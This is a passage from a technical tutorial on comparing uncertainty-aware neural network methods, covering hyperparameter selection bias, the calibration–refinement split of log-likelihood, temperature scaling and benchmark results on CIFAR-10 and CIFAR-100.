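Choosing settings by their test scores makes a method look better even when all the settings are equally good. If the scores of ten such settings on one test split differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the best will look about 0.08 nats better than average, a gap equal to most of dropout's 0.11-nat lead over PBP on Boston.

Tables should therefore state which data were used to choose the settings. A caption in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) refers to results for "the best set of hyperparameters". This common phrase is harmless if "best" means best on validation data. Kurle and colleagues list BALI's final settings but not the data used to choose them, and they say the method is sensitive to these choices. The settings are nearly the same across all seven data sets, which reduces the risk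 of overfitting to a test set.

The size of the search matters too, but a large grid does not guarantee a strong baseline. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) discloses far more than usual about its deep ensemble baseline. It gives the full grid of 432 combinations, covering the number of networks, their architecture, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the strength of the weight penalty. Yet the ensemble's NLL on Boston is 3.75, with an RMSE of 3.92. The RMSE check, which takes seconds, shows that one constant predictive width with the same RMSE would have given about 2.79. Even the trivial forecast that ignores the inputs scores about 3.64. A few very overconfident misses over the five trials could explain the ensemble's result.

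### A minimal protocol

The cleanest comparison changes one thing at a time. Gal and Ghahramani ran one such test on Boston, repeating their experiment with the dropout rate set to zero. The log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59 and the RMSE rose from 2.97 to 3.07. Accuracy accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.13-nat difference, and dropout's effect on the predictive distribution accounts for the rest. Comparisons between different methods need more care:

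1. **Splits.** Run every method on the same train and test cases. Gal published the 20 standard splits with the dropout code.
2. **Network and noise model.** Use one architecture. If one method predicts an input-dependent variance, let the others do so too, or add a constant-variance version of the first.
3. **Training length.** Give every method the same running time, or train every method until its validation score stops improving. Equal epochs are fair only if the number is large enough for the slowest method, and 400 was too few for dropout.
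4. **Search budget.** Try the same number of settings for each method, choose on validation data only, and publish the ranges. If the winning value lies at the edge of its range, extend the range and search again.
5. **Noise level.** After training, refit the noise level of every method on the same held-out data.

For a method that makes T predictions ŷₜ per case, the last step means choosing the σ that maximises the validation score

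Σᵢ log [ (1/T) Σₜ N(yᵢ ; ŷᵢₜ, σ²) ]

where N is the Gaussian density. This needs no retraining, because the predictions stay the same while σ changes. It also separates the noise level used for scoring from the weight decay, which MC dropout ties together. If the network predicts its own variances, one factor that multiplies all of them does the same job. On Yacht, 20% of the training data is only about 55 cases, so cross-validation is safer than one validation split, whose choice can be unstable.

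Refitting the noise level hides how well a method inferred it. A method like BALI is meant to infer a good noise level without any search, and its users will rely on that level. The table should therefore give each method's score before and after the refit.

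## Splitting a classification score into calibration and refinement

Refitting the noise level on held-out data makes regression methods easier to compare. Fitting a single temperature parameter on held-out data serves a similar purpose for classifiers. The resulting drop in NLL measures how much of the original NLL came from badly chosen confidence, and the remaining NLL mostly reflects how well the network tells the classes apart.

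### The two terms

Take all the images to which a classifier assigns the same probabilities p, and let c be the frequencies of the true classes among them. If p puts 80% on "cat" but only 70% of these images show cats, p and c differ. The expected NLL of the group is

−Σ cₖ ln pₖ = KL(c ‖ p) + H(c)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true frequencies to the stated probabilities. The second, H(c) = −Σ cₖ ln cₖ, is the entropy of the true frequencies, which is the NLL the group would have if p equalled c. Averaging over all the groups gives

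expected NLL = calibration error + refinement error

The calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and it is zero only if the two always match. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls it the Kullback–Leibler calibration error, to distinguish it from versions based on other proper scores. It differs from the more common expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy and is hard to estimate well.

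The refinement error is the average entropy. It is low when images with the same prediction nearly always belong to the same class, whatever the predicted numbers are. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that it is also the lowest expected NLL that anyone could reach by applying a function to the classifier's predictions. The best such function replaces each p with its c, and the calibration error is the amount by which this reduces the expected NLL.

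Low calibration error alone does not make a forecast good. The uniform forecast on CIFAR-10 has zero calibration error because each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so its NLL of 2.30 is all refinement error.

### A miscalibrated classifier that wins

Suppose two classifiers choose among 10 classes. Classifier A is right 95% of the time and always assigns its chosen class a probability of 99%. Classifier B is right 94% of the time and always assigns its chosen class a probability of 94%. Both split the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes, and when either is wrong, the true class is equally likely to be any of those nine.

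| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 99% | 0.010 | 6.80 | 0.350 |
| B | 94% | 94% | 0.062 | 5.01 | 0.359 |
| A, recalibrated | 95% | 95% | 0.051 | 5.19 | 0.308 |

A has a lower NLL than B even though A is wrong five times as often as its confidence implies and B is perfectly calibrated. Judging calibration by NLL would therefore wrongly rank A above B.

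Changing A's confidence to 95% lowers its NLL to 0.308. The reduction of 0.041 nats is A's calibration error, and the remaining 0.308 is its refinement error. B's 0.359 is all refinement error. Recalibrating A increases its lead over B from 0.009 nats to 0.050. In this example, the 0.050 lead comes from A's one extra percentage point of accuracy.

A's wrong answers are 5% of the cases but account for 0.340 of its 0.350 nats, so its score depends heavily on the tiny probability it assigns to the true class on those images. If A's confidence were 99.9%, its accuracy would be the same, but its NLL would be 0.456, about 0.10 worse than B's.

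### What refinement error contains

Refinement error is the sum of the irreducible loss and the grouping loss. The irreducible loss is the NLL from predicting the true class probabilities for each image. It is above zero if some images are ambiguous, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. The grouping loss comes from giving the same prediction to images whose true probabilities differ.

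A gives all its images the same confidence, so it could have a large grouping loss. Suppose that 90% of its images are clear and the true probability of its chosen class is 99%, while the other 10% are blurred and the true probability is 59%. Overall accuracy is still 95%. A forecaster who told the two kinds apart and gave each its own probability would have an NLL of 0.228. A's 0.350 then consists of:

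| Part of A's NLL | Nats | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error | 0.041 | changing the confidence from 99% to 95% |
| Grouping loss | 0.080 | a network that separates clear images from blurred ones |
| Irreducible loss | 0.228 | nothing |

Once A's confidence is 95%, its calibration curve is perfect, but A is still far too confident on every blurred image. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes this as information lost when a model compresses its input into a score, and notes that calibration curves cannot show this loss. No function of A's predictions can recover the lost information, because A makes identical predictions for both kinds of image.

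In real benchmarks, the two parts of refinement error are hard to separate. The standard CIFAR labels give one class per image, which does not show how ambiguous the image is. Benchmark tables can therefore show calibration and refinement separately, but usually cannot split refinement further.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed the correction that most papers now use. A classifier computes a logit zₖ for each class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T first:

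qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it on the top class. T = 1.32 lowers classifier A's top-class probability from 99% to 95%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who fitted the same parameter to test whether a binary forecaster's probabilities were calibrated.

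To fit T:

1. Save the logits and true classes for a held-out set that the network did not train on. The saved probabilities work equally well, because raising them to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result.
2. Find the T that minimises the NLL on that set, leaving the network's weights alone.
3. Apply this T to the test set and compute the NLL there. With the sign reversed, this is the calibrated log-likelihood.

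The best T is easy to find because the NLL is convex in 1/T, with a single minimum if the network gets at least one held-out case wrong. If the network gets every case right, which can happen when the held-out set is too small, the NLL keeps falling as T goes to zero, and the fitted model gives its predicted class a probability of 1. To prevent this, Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1, and Berta and colleagues mix a small share of the uniform distribution into the predictions.

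At the best temperature, the NLL on the held-out set equals the average entropy of the rescaled predictions, so comparing the two is a quick test for overconfidence. When classifier A predicts with 99% confidence, its entropy is 0.078 but its NLL is 0.350. At 95% confidence, both are 0.308.

Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, because dividing all the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. Temperature scaling also leaves the refinement error unchanged, because it never merges two different predictions. Any gain in expected NLL must therefore come from lower calibration error.

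One temperature removes all of A's calibration error because A has only one level of confidence to correct. Real classifiers can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, gives the example of a two-class model that predicts 60% when the true frequency is 50%, and 90% when it is 99%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the calibration error is 0.046 nats. The best temperature is about 0.67, which makes both predictions more confident. The 90% moves to 96%, closer to the true frequency, but the 60% moves to 65%, which is further from it. The calibration error falls only to 0.029, so more than half of it remains.

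### Overconfidence late in training

Guo and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy could move in opposite directions during training. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, test error and test NLL both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten. The NLL then rose while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly. After that, it can lower its training NLL by raising its confidence, but it also becomes more confident on test images, which it still often misclassifies. An older 5-layer network was less accurate on the same data but much better calibrated. Scaling the 110-layer network's logits by a single temperature cut its test NLL from 1.116 to 0.861 without changing any predicted class.

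The networks in that study date from 2017, and the size of the effect depends on the architecture and training recipe. The choice of epoch still matters when comparing tables, however. If one paper reports NLL at the last epoch and another at the epoch with the best validation NLL, the first paper's network may be more accurate and still have a worse NLL.

### Choosing the epoch by refinement error

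Berta and colleagues use this observation to choose a training epoch. Since temperature scaling can remove much of the calibration error after training, they pick the epoch with the lowest refinement error. They estimate refinement error by fitting a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and recording the remaining NLL.

In one training run of a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest validation NLL was a compromise that minimized neither, and refinement error reached its minimum later. The network was trained without weight decay to exaggerate the effect, so the plot illustrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect usually is.

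The size comes from a separate benchmark with ordinary settings. They trained two kinds of network for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ten times each, with 10% of the training data held out for validation. They then applied temperature scaling to every selected network, regardless of the selection rule. The table gives the average test NLL.

| Data set and network | Stop on validation NLL | Stop on validation accuracy | Stop on validation NLL after scaling |
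| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule gained about 0.03 nats over stopping on validation NLL, with confidence intervals of ±0.004 to ±0.008. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 0.003 and 0.007 nats, and the intervals overlap. On SVHN the rule gained essentially nothing. Every method in a CIFAR-100 table should therefore use the same stopping rule, because the rule alone can produce a difference of 0.03 nats.

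ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed, from 73.2% under the old rule to 73.0% under the new one. Two networks with the same accuracy can differ in refinement, because refinement also depends on whether the network assigns lower confidence to the images it misclassifies, and on how it divides probability among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 95.1% accuracy and the same confidence for every image, like A, could not have an NLL below about 0.303, but the ResNet-18 with that accuracy has an NLL of 0.154.

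Berta and colleagues also ran experiments on 196 tabular data sets, using two kinds of neural network and boosted decision trees. Choosing the epoch and settings by NLL after temperature scaling helped on most of the data sets with at least 10,000 cases. Results on smaller data sets were noisy, probably because the validation sets were too small to fit and compare temperatures reliably.

They explain why the minima differ with a simple model in which two classes have Gaussian inputs with equal covariance. The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight vector. The vector's direction determines the refinement error. Its length determines how confident the predictions are, and the calibration error is zero at exactly one length. Training need not reach the best direction and the right length at the same time. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this model it removes the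 calibration error completely. When the model has many weak features and a few strong ones, refinement error, rather than calibration error, reaches its minimum first.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

The networks in these experiments passed over the same training images hundreds of times. Berta and colleagues cite work by others showing that large models trained in a single pass over a huge data set are often well calibrated without correction, presumably because they have less chance to overfit. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small data set, and the models tend to lose their calibration.

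Mattei and Loureiro report the same pattern for language models, again drawing on other people's experiments. After pretraining, the models are fairly well calibrated, both at predicting the next token and at answering questions. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worsens their calibration, as does chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Berta and colleagues suggest that using refinement error to decide when to stop fine-tuning could help, but they do not test this.

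Two networks with the same architecture can therefore need very different temperatures if one started from pretrained weights. Comparing their NLL in a benchmark table without temperature scaling mixes the effects of the method and the training history.

### Does one temperature measure calibration error?

The calibration error in the decomposition allows any correction to the predicted probabilities, while temperature scaling allows only corrections from a one-parameter family. One could fairly object that the split between calibration and refinement then depends on the chosen family. A method whose miscalibration a temperature can correct would appear to have low refinement error, while more complicated miscalibration would be partly counted as refinement error.

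Recalibration splits the score imperfectly, but the direction of the error is known. No recalibration function can reduce the expected NLL below the refinement error. On average, the NLL after scaling therefore overestimates the refinement error, and the reduction in NLL underestimates the calibration error. This holds for every family of recalibration functions, as long as the test cases are not used in the fit. If temperature scaling lowers the NLL by 0.04 nats on a large test set, the calibration error is at least about 0.04 nats.

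The calibration error that remains after temperature scaling has to be measured. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that temperature scaling can be insufficient even in very simple problems. If two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the ideal correction for a logistic regression is quadratic in the logit, but temperature scaling is linear. With more classes, the natural correction mixes the logits of different classes.

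Matrix scaling multiplies the vector of logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. It is difficult to fit because it has so many parameters, 10,100 on CIFAR-100. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 images, the test error of a 110-layer network rose from 27.8% to 38.8%. Structured matrix scaling fits a temperature first, then adds the matrix with penalties that weaken as the held-out set grows, so it stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce.

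With that safeguard, more flexible corrections do better than a single temperature. *CalArena* ran 20 multi-class vision experiments, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and scored each correction by the share of other corrections it beat on the Brier score. Structured matrix scaling scored highest, at nearly 95%, followed by two corrections with separate parameters for each class. All three scored higher than a single temperature. On 520 tabular experiments, structured matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.022 on average and a single temperature lowered it by 0.002, though both averages are uncertain.

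More flexible calibration methods do not always help. On the same tabular tasks, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function for each class, improved the Brier score but raised NLL by 0.14, because it can give the true class a probability near zero. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, matrix methods would need about a million parameters and were too slow to run. The best method there was a weighted average of the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and the uniform distribution. Ordinary vector scaling, with two parameters per class, ranked below temperature scaling, which uses one parameter in total.

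Even when richer corrections often beat temperature scaling, the margin can be small. In the 2017 results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no richer correction brought any network's NLL more than 0.006 below what temperature scaling achieved. Better regularisation may find larger gains, but on data like these the choice of correction family is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.05 nats between two methods after temperature scaling. It could explain a gap of 0.005. When the gap is that small, fitting a structured correction to both methods on the same held-out images would show whether the ranking survives.

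## Comparing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Fitting a temperature can change a network's NLL by more than most new methods do. A CIFAR table that skips this step may therefore rank methods largely by how well their confidence happened to come out of training. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, checked how much this matters by training and scoring nine methods under one set-up. Each method averages the class probabilities from several networks, or from several versions of one network. Three of the nine are deep ensembles, MC dropout and the mean-field form of variational inference. The other six are:

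- **Snapshot ensembles** train one network while the learning rate repeatedly falls to near zero and jumps back up, and save a copy at the end of each cycle.
- **Cyclical SGLD** does the same but adds noise to the gradients and saves three copies per cycle, as an approximate way to sample from the posterior.
- **Fast geometric ensembling** starts from a mostly trained network and saves a copy every two or four epochs.
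- **SWAG** keeps training at a constant learning rate, fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through, and samples networks from that Gaussian.
- **The Laplace approximation** centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss.
- **Test-time augmentation** shows one network several random flips and crops of the same test image.

On both CIFAR data sets, they used VGG16, ResNets with 110 and 164 layers, and a WideResNet. They trained 128 ordinary networks for each architecture on each data set, 1,024 in all. Within an architecture, every method had the same weight decay and therefore the same prior. For most other settings, they kept the values from each method's original paper, which may not suit every ensemble size.

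### The calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha and colleagues found that the ranking of methods, including which comes first, can depend on the temperature. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles of VGG16 and WideResNet networks ranked first only after temperature scaling. The clearest case was on ImageNet, where adding test-time augmentation to an ensemble of 50 networks cut its error from 20.6% to 19.4% but worsened its log-likelihood, because the extreme random crops moved the temperature away from its nearly ideal value. With a fitted temperature, the augmented ensemble had the better negative log-likelihood, 0.739 against 0.788.

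They therefore recommend comparing methods only by the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the test log-likelihood at the best temperature. This treats the model and its temperature correction as one system.

The temperature needs held-out data, and CIFAR has no official validation set. Holding out training images leaves less data for training, so the resulting networks aren't comparable with those trained on all 50,000 images. Splitting the test set once avoids that problem but makes the score noisier. Ashukha and colleagues use what they call test-time cross-validation:

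1. Divide the 10,000 test images at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and score the other half with it.
3. Swap the halves and do the same again.
4. Repeat with five random divisions and average the scores.

Each image is scored with a temperature fitted only on other images. Fitting one parameter on 5,000 images should lower the average test log-likelihood by only about 1/(2 × 5,000) = 0.0001 nats. The procedure would be much less safe for a correction with thousands of parameters.

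### Which leads survive scaling

The table gives calibrated NLL on CIFAR-10 with ten networks or samples per method. Lower is better.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet110 | ResNet164 | WideResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary network | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Dropout | 0.224 | – | – | 0.119 |
| Laplace | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Variational inference | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.127 |
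| SWAG | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

Ashukha and colleagues say that scaling makes the gaps between Bayesian and ordinary networks much less pronounced. On the ResNets and the WideResNet, an ordinary network mostly matches dropout, Laplace and variational inference, with differences of at most 0.006 nats. SWAG keeps a lead of 0.011 to 0.020 on those architectures and a larger one on VGG16. Deep ensembles are well ahead everywhere.

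On CIFAR-100, a single ordinary WideResNet had a calibrated negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.797. With 100 samples, the NLL was 0.751 for dropout, 0.685 for variational inference and 0.614 for SWAG. Variational inference improved on the ordinary network by 0.11 nats, although its error was only 0.6 percentage points lower. Dropout's error was almost the same as the ordinary network's, 19.2% against 19.3%, so higher accuracy can't explain its improvement of 0.046 nats. Dropout may have assigned lower confidence to the images it misclassified.

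Test-time augmentation of one ordinary network is a simpler baseline that is competitive with several of these methods. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, averaging one network's predictions over ten random flips and crops gave a calibrated NLL of 0.174. This was better than dropout, Laplace or variational inference with ten samples and no augmentation, which use the same number of predictions per image. Augmentation improved those three methods too, but only to about the same level as the augmented ordinary network (0.169 for variational inference, 0.171 for Laplace and 0.177 for dropout). It slightly worsened the deep ensemble on this architecture, from 0.148 to 0.152. If a paper compares a sampling method with a single unaugmented prediction, the method's apparent gain may be one that any averaging would give.

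### How closely the score follows accuracy

Across the methods and architectures, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. In a linear fit, accuracy would therefore account for at least 74% of the variance in log-likelihood before scaling and at least 90% after.

This correlation covers ensembles of very different sizes and quality, so two methods with equal accuracy need not have equal NLL, as the dropout result on CIFAR-100 shows. Comparing methods on both accuracy and calibrated NLL is more useful, because it shows whether they differ more in NLL than their accuracies would suggest.

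### Deep ensemble equivalents

A gain of 0.02 nats means different things on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert each score into a number of independently trained networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of method m with k samples is

DEE(m, k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL of a deep ensemble of size l ≥ CLL of m with k samples

where CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood. They measure the deep ensemble at whole-number sizes and interpolate linearly between them. SWAG with ten samples on VGG16 and CIFAR-100, for example, has an equivalent of 3.4, so it scores between ensembles of three and four networks.

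The next table gives the equivalents for 100 samples.

| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
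| Laplace | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Averaging 100 dropout predictions performs as well as an ensemble of between 1 and 1.5 independently trained networks. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to how widely each one explores the possible solutions. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference stay close to one solution, while snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD visit several. The ranking was similar on the ResNets, where dropout was not included. There, variational inference matched ensembles of 1.3 to 1.6 networks, and SWAG matched ensembles of 2.0 to 3.8.

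A difference of one network in the score corresponds to a smaller difference in NLL as ensembles grow. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble's calibrated NLL was 1.092 with one network, 0.840 with five, 0.794 with ten and 0.723 with a hundred. Each added network lowers the NLL by about 0.06 nats on average at first, but by less than 0.001 on average beyond ten. The gap between 26.8 and 28.2 in the table is therefore only about a thousandth of a nat, while the gap between 1.1 and 2.2 is large.

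The deep ensemble equivalent also depends on how well the deep ensemble's individual networks were trained. On CIFAR-10, snapshot ensembles of WideResNets matched a deep ensemble of 100 networks with only about 70 snapshots. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the deep ensemble's networks were underfitted.

Finally, the score is based on the number of predictions and does not include the computation used for training. On CIFAR, snapshot methods, including fast geometric ensembles, needed two to five times fewer training epochs than deep ensembles of the same quality, but up to 25 times more computation for each prediction. Which method uses less computation overall depends on how often the model will be used.

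### Reading one table line by line

Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, report accuracy, ECE and NLL for the same networks before and after scaling, so their table is good for practising this kind of reading. They took trained networks from public repositories, fitted temperatures on 5,000 of the CIFAR test images and scored the networks on the other 5,000.

The rows below are for CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy is the ordinary NLL training loss. Label smoothing takes 5% of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Focal loss, here at its strongest setting, reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies confidently.

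| Network | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | Cross-entropy | 75.3% | 20.9% | 2.063 | 1.200 |
| ResNet50 | Cross-entropy | 76.0% | 18.1% | 1.582 | 1.089 |
| ResNet110 | Cross-entropy | 76.4% | 19.8% | 1.843 | 1.074 |
| WideResNet | Cross-entropy | 78.3% | 16.3% | 1.437 | 0.979 |
| DenseNet121 | Label smoothing | 75.5% | 13.3% | 1.435 | 1.375 |
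| ResNet50 | Label smoothing | 76.2% | 8.2% | 1.230 | 1.220 |
| ResNet110 | Label smoothing | 76.0% | 11.4% | 1.363 | 1.325 |
| WideResNet | Label smoothing | 78.1% | 5.3% | 1.109 | 1.109 |
| DenseNet121 | Focal | 76.1% | 4.5% | 0.903 | 0.902 |
| ResNet50 | Focal | 77.1% | 5.0% | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| ResNet110 | Focal | 76.3% | 9.2% | 0.941 | 0.922 |
| WideResNet | Focal | 79.7% | 2.2% | 0.759 | 0.755 |

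In the cross-entropy rows, the NLLs span 0.63 nats before scaling, and ResNet50's is 0.26 lower than ResNet110's. After scaling, the span shrinks to 0.22 and the networks rank in order of accuracy. ResNet50's NLL is then 0.015 higher than ResNet110's, a difference too small to mean much on 5,000 images. About two thirds of the original spread came from overconfidence, and the rest follows accuracy at roughly 0.075 nats per percentage point.

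Before scaling, label smoothing has a lower NLL than cross-entropy on all four architectures, by 0.33 to 0.63 nats. After scaling, its NLL is higher on all four, by 0.13 to 0.25 nats, although accuracy differs by at most half a point. Label smoothing set the overall level of confidence better but made the probabilities less informative in other ways, so a table of only unscaled results would make it look like a clear improvement in uncertainty.

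On DenseNet121, focal loss gives a lower NLL than cross-entropy, by 1.16 nats before scaling and 0.30 after. The focal network is 0.8 points more accurate, but at the rate above that explains only about 0.06 of the remaining gap. On ResNet110, focal loss still has the lower NLL, by 0.15, despite slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. Giving each class its own scaling factor barely changes the gap, since DenseNet121's cross-entropy NLL falls only from 1.200 to 1.183. After scaling, ECE differs little between the two networks, at 4.8% for cross-entropy and 4.0% for focal loss.

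Smaller networks in the same study show that a less accurate classifier can have a better NLL before scaling. ResNet20 has an accuracy of 67.8% and an NLL of 1.267, while ResNet56 has 72.0% and 1.340. After scaling, ResNet56 has the lower NLL, 1.069 against 1.155. Higher accuracy doesn't always come with a lower scaled NLL, though. VGG19 has an accuracy of 73.1%, about five points higher than ResNet20, but practically the same scaled NLL, 1.158.

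The training recipe affects test NLL as much as the architecture does. Vasilev and D'yakonov scored two apparently ordinary DenseNet121 classifiers from different repositories on CIFAR-10. One had an NLL of 0.422 before scaling and 0.216 after, while the other had 0.257 both before and after. A paper that used the first network without scaling as its baseline would overstate its own method's improvement by about 0.2 nats.

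### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Papers still differ on whether they scale temperatures. Berta and colleagues (2025) fitted a temperature for every network in their study of early stopping. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy, NLL and ECE without temperature scaling. Its method compresses a teacher ensemble into a smaller model that generates new ensemble members from a learned Gaussian process.

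| Work | Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | Scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashukha and colleagues, 2020 | One WideResNet | 96.3% | 0.125 | 80.7% | 0.797 | Yes |
| Ashukha and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet, 100 dropout samples | 96.4% | 0.117 | 80.8% | 0.751 | Yes |
| Ashukha and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet, 100 snapshots | 97.1% | 0.090 | 83.9% | 0.582 | Yes |
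| Berta and colleagues, 2025 | One ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 0.154 | 73.0% | 0.983 | Yes |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | Teacher ensemble | 94.2% | 0.154 | 81.4% | 0.717 | No |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | Their compressed model | 93.4% | 0.225 | 79.7% | 0.897 | No |

The newer scores are no better than the older ones because these papers study training and compression methods at moderate network sizes, not record performance. The WideResNets that Berta and colleagues trained also scored close to the 2020 figures. The training sets differ too, since Park and colleagues trained their teachers on 80% of the training images, Berta and colleagues used 90%, and Ashukha and colleagues used all of them.

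The lack of scaling probably matters little for the teacher ensemble, whose ECE is 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on CIFAR-100. It matters more for the compressed models. On CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues' model has an ECE of 9.5% and an NLL 0.144 nats lower than that of an ensemble of small networks, each trained to copy one teacher, which has an ECE of 12.9%. In the study by Vasilev and D'yakonov, scaling lowered the NLL of CIFAR-100 networks by 0.02 to 0.09 nats when their ECE was 9% to 10%, and by 0.06 to 0.15 nats when it was about 13%. If the compressed models behave similarly, scaling might remove nearly half of the lead.

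The ResNet20 pattern appears on a larger scale in their results for the methods Hydra and Proxy-EnD². Hydra classifies 77.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 67.6% for Proxy-EnD², but its NLL is worse (1.291 against 1.236). Hydra also has a higher ECE, 12.7% against 7.4%, so its overconfidence may well explain its worse NLL.

### Calibrating an ensemble as a whole

There are two ways to calibrate an ensemble with a single temperature. *Pool-then-calibrate* averages the members' probabilities and scales the result, while *calibrate-then-pool* scales each member's predictions before averaging. Both use the same temperature for every image, regardless of how much the members disagree on it.

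Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add a second number for this purpose. Let fₘ be the logits of member m and f̄ the average logits over all M members. The prediction is

p = (1/M) Σ softmax( [ f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄) ] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature for every member, and c₂ increases or decreases the disagreement between them. Setting both to 1 leaves the ensemble unchanged. JUCAL tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

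A two-member ensemble on a two-class problem illustrates the difference. On the first image, both members have a logit difference of 2 in favour of class A, so the ensemble gives A a probability of 88%. On the second image, the differences are 4 and 0, and the ensemble gives A 74%. Setting c₂ = 2 changes the differences on the second image to 6 and −2, which lowers A's probability to 56%, while the first image stays at 88%. A single temperature above 1 would have lowered A's probability on both images.

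Heiss and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but their numeric tables cover text classification. On SetFit, a three-class text task, pool-then-calibrate lowered the NLL of a five-model ensemble only from 0.547 to 0.543, while JUCAL lowered it to 0.497. A pool-then-calibrated ensemble of 50 models reached 0.531. On IMDB film reviews, JUCAL's second constant hardly helped: one temperature lowered the five-model ensemble's NLL from 0.117 to 0.102, and JUCAL lowered it to 0.101. The held-out sets in these tasks had between 5,000 and 112,000 cases, and Heiss and colleagues list their reliance on large calibration sets as a limitation.

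JUCAL raises a new question of fairness in benchmark tables because its constant c₂ has no effect on a single network, which has no disagreement between members to scale. The constant can also change which class an ensemble predicts, as well as its confidence. A table that uses c₂ should therefore also show the ensemble's score with a single temperature, so that readers can compare all models on equal terms and treat the gain from c₂ as part of the ensemble method.

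### What the test images can and can't support

Misclassified examples account for most of a good classifier's NLL. For any perfectly calibrated prediction, the cases where the top class is wrong contribute more to the expected loss than the cases where it is right. At 96% confidence in one of two classes, the wrong cases contribute about 77% of the total. Ashukha and colleagues' WideResNet misclassifies 370 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so if it is close to calibrated, those images account for more than half of its NLL of 0.125.

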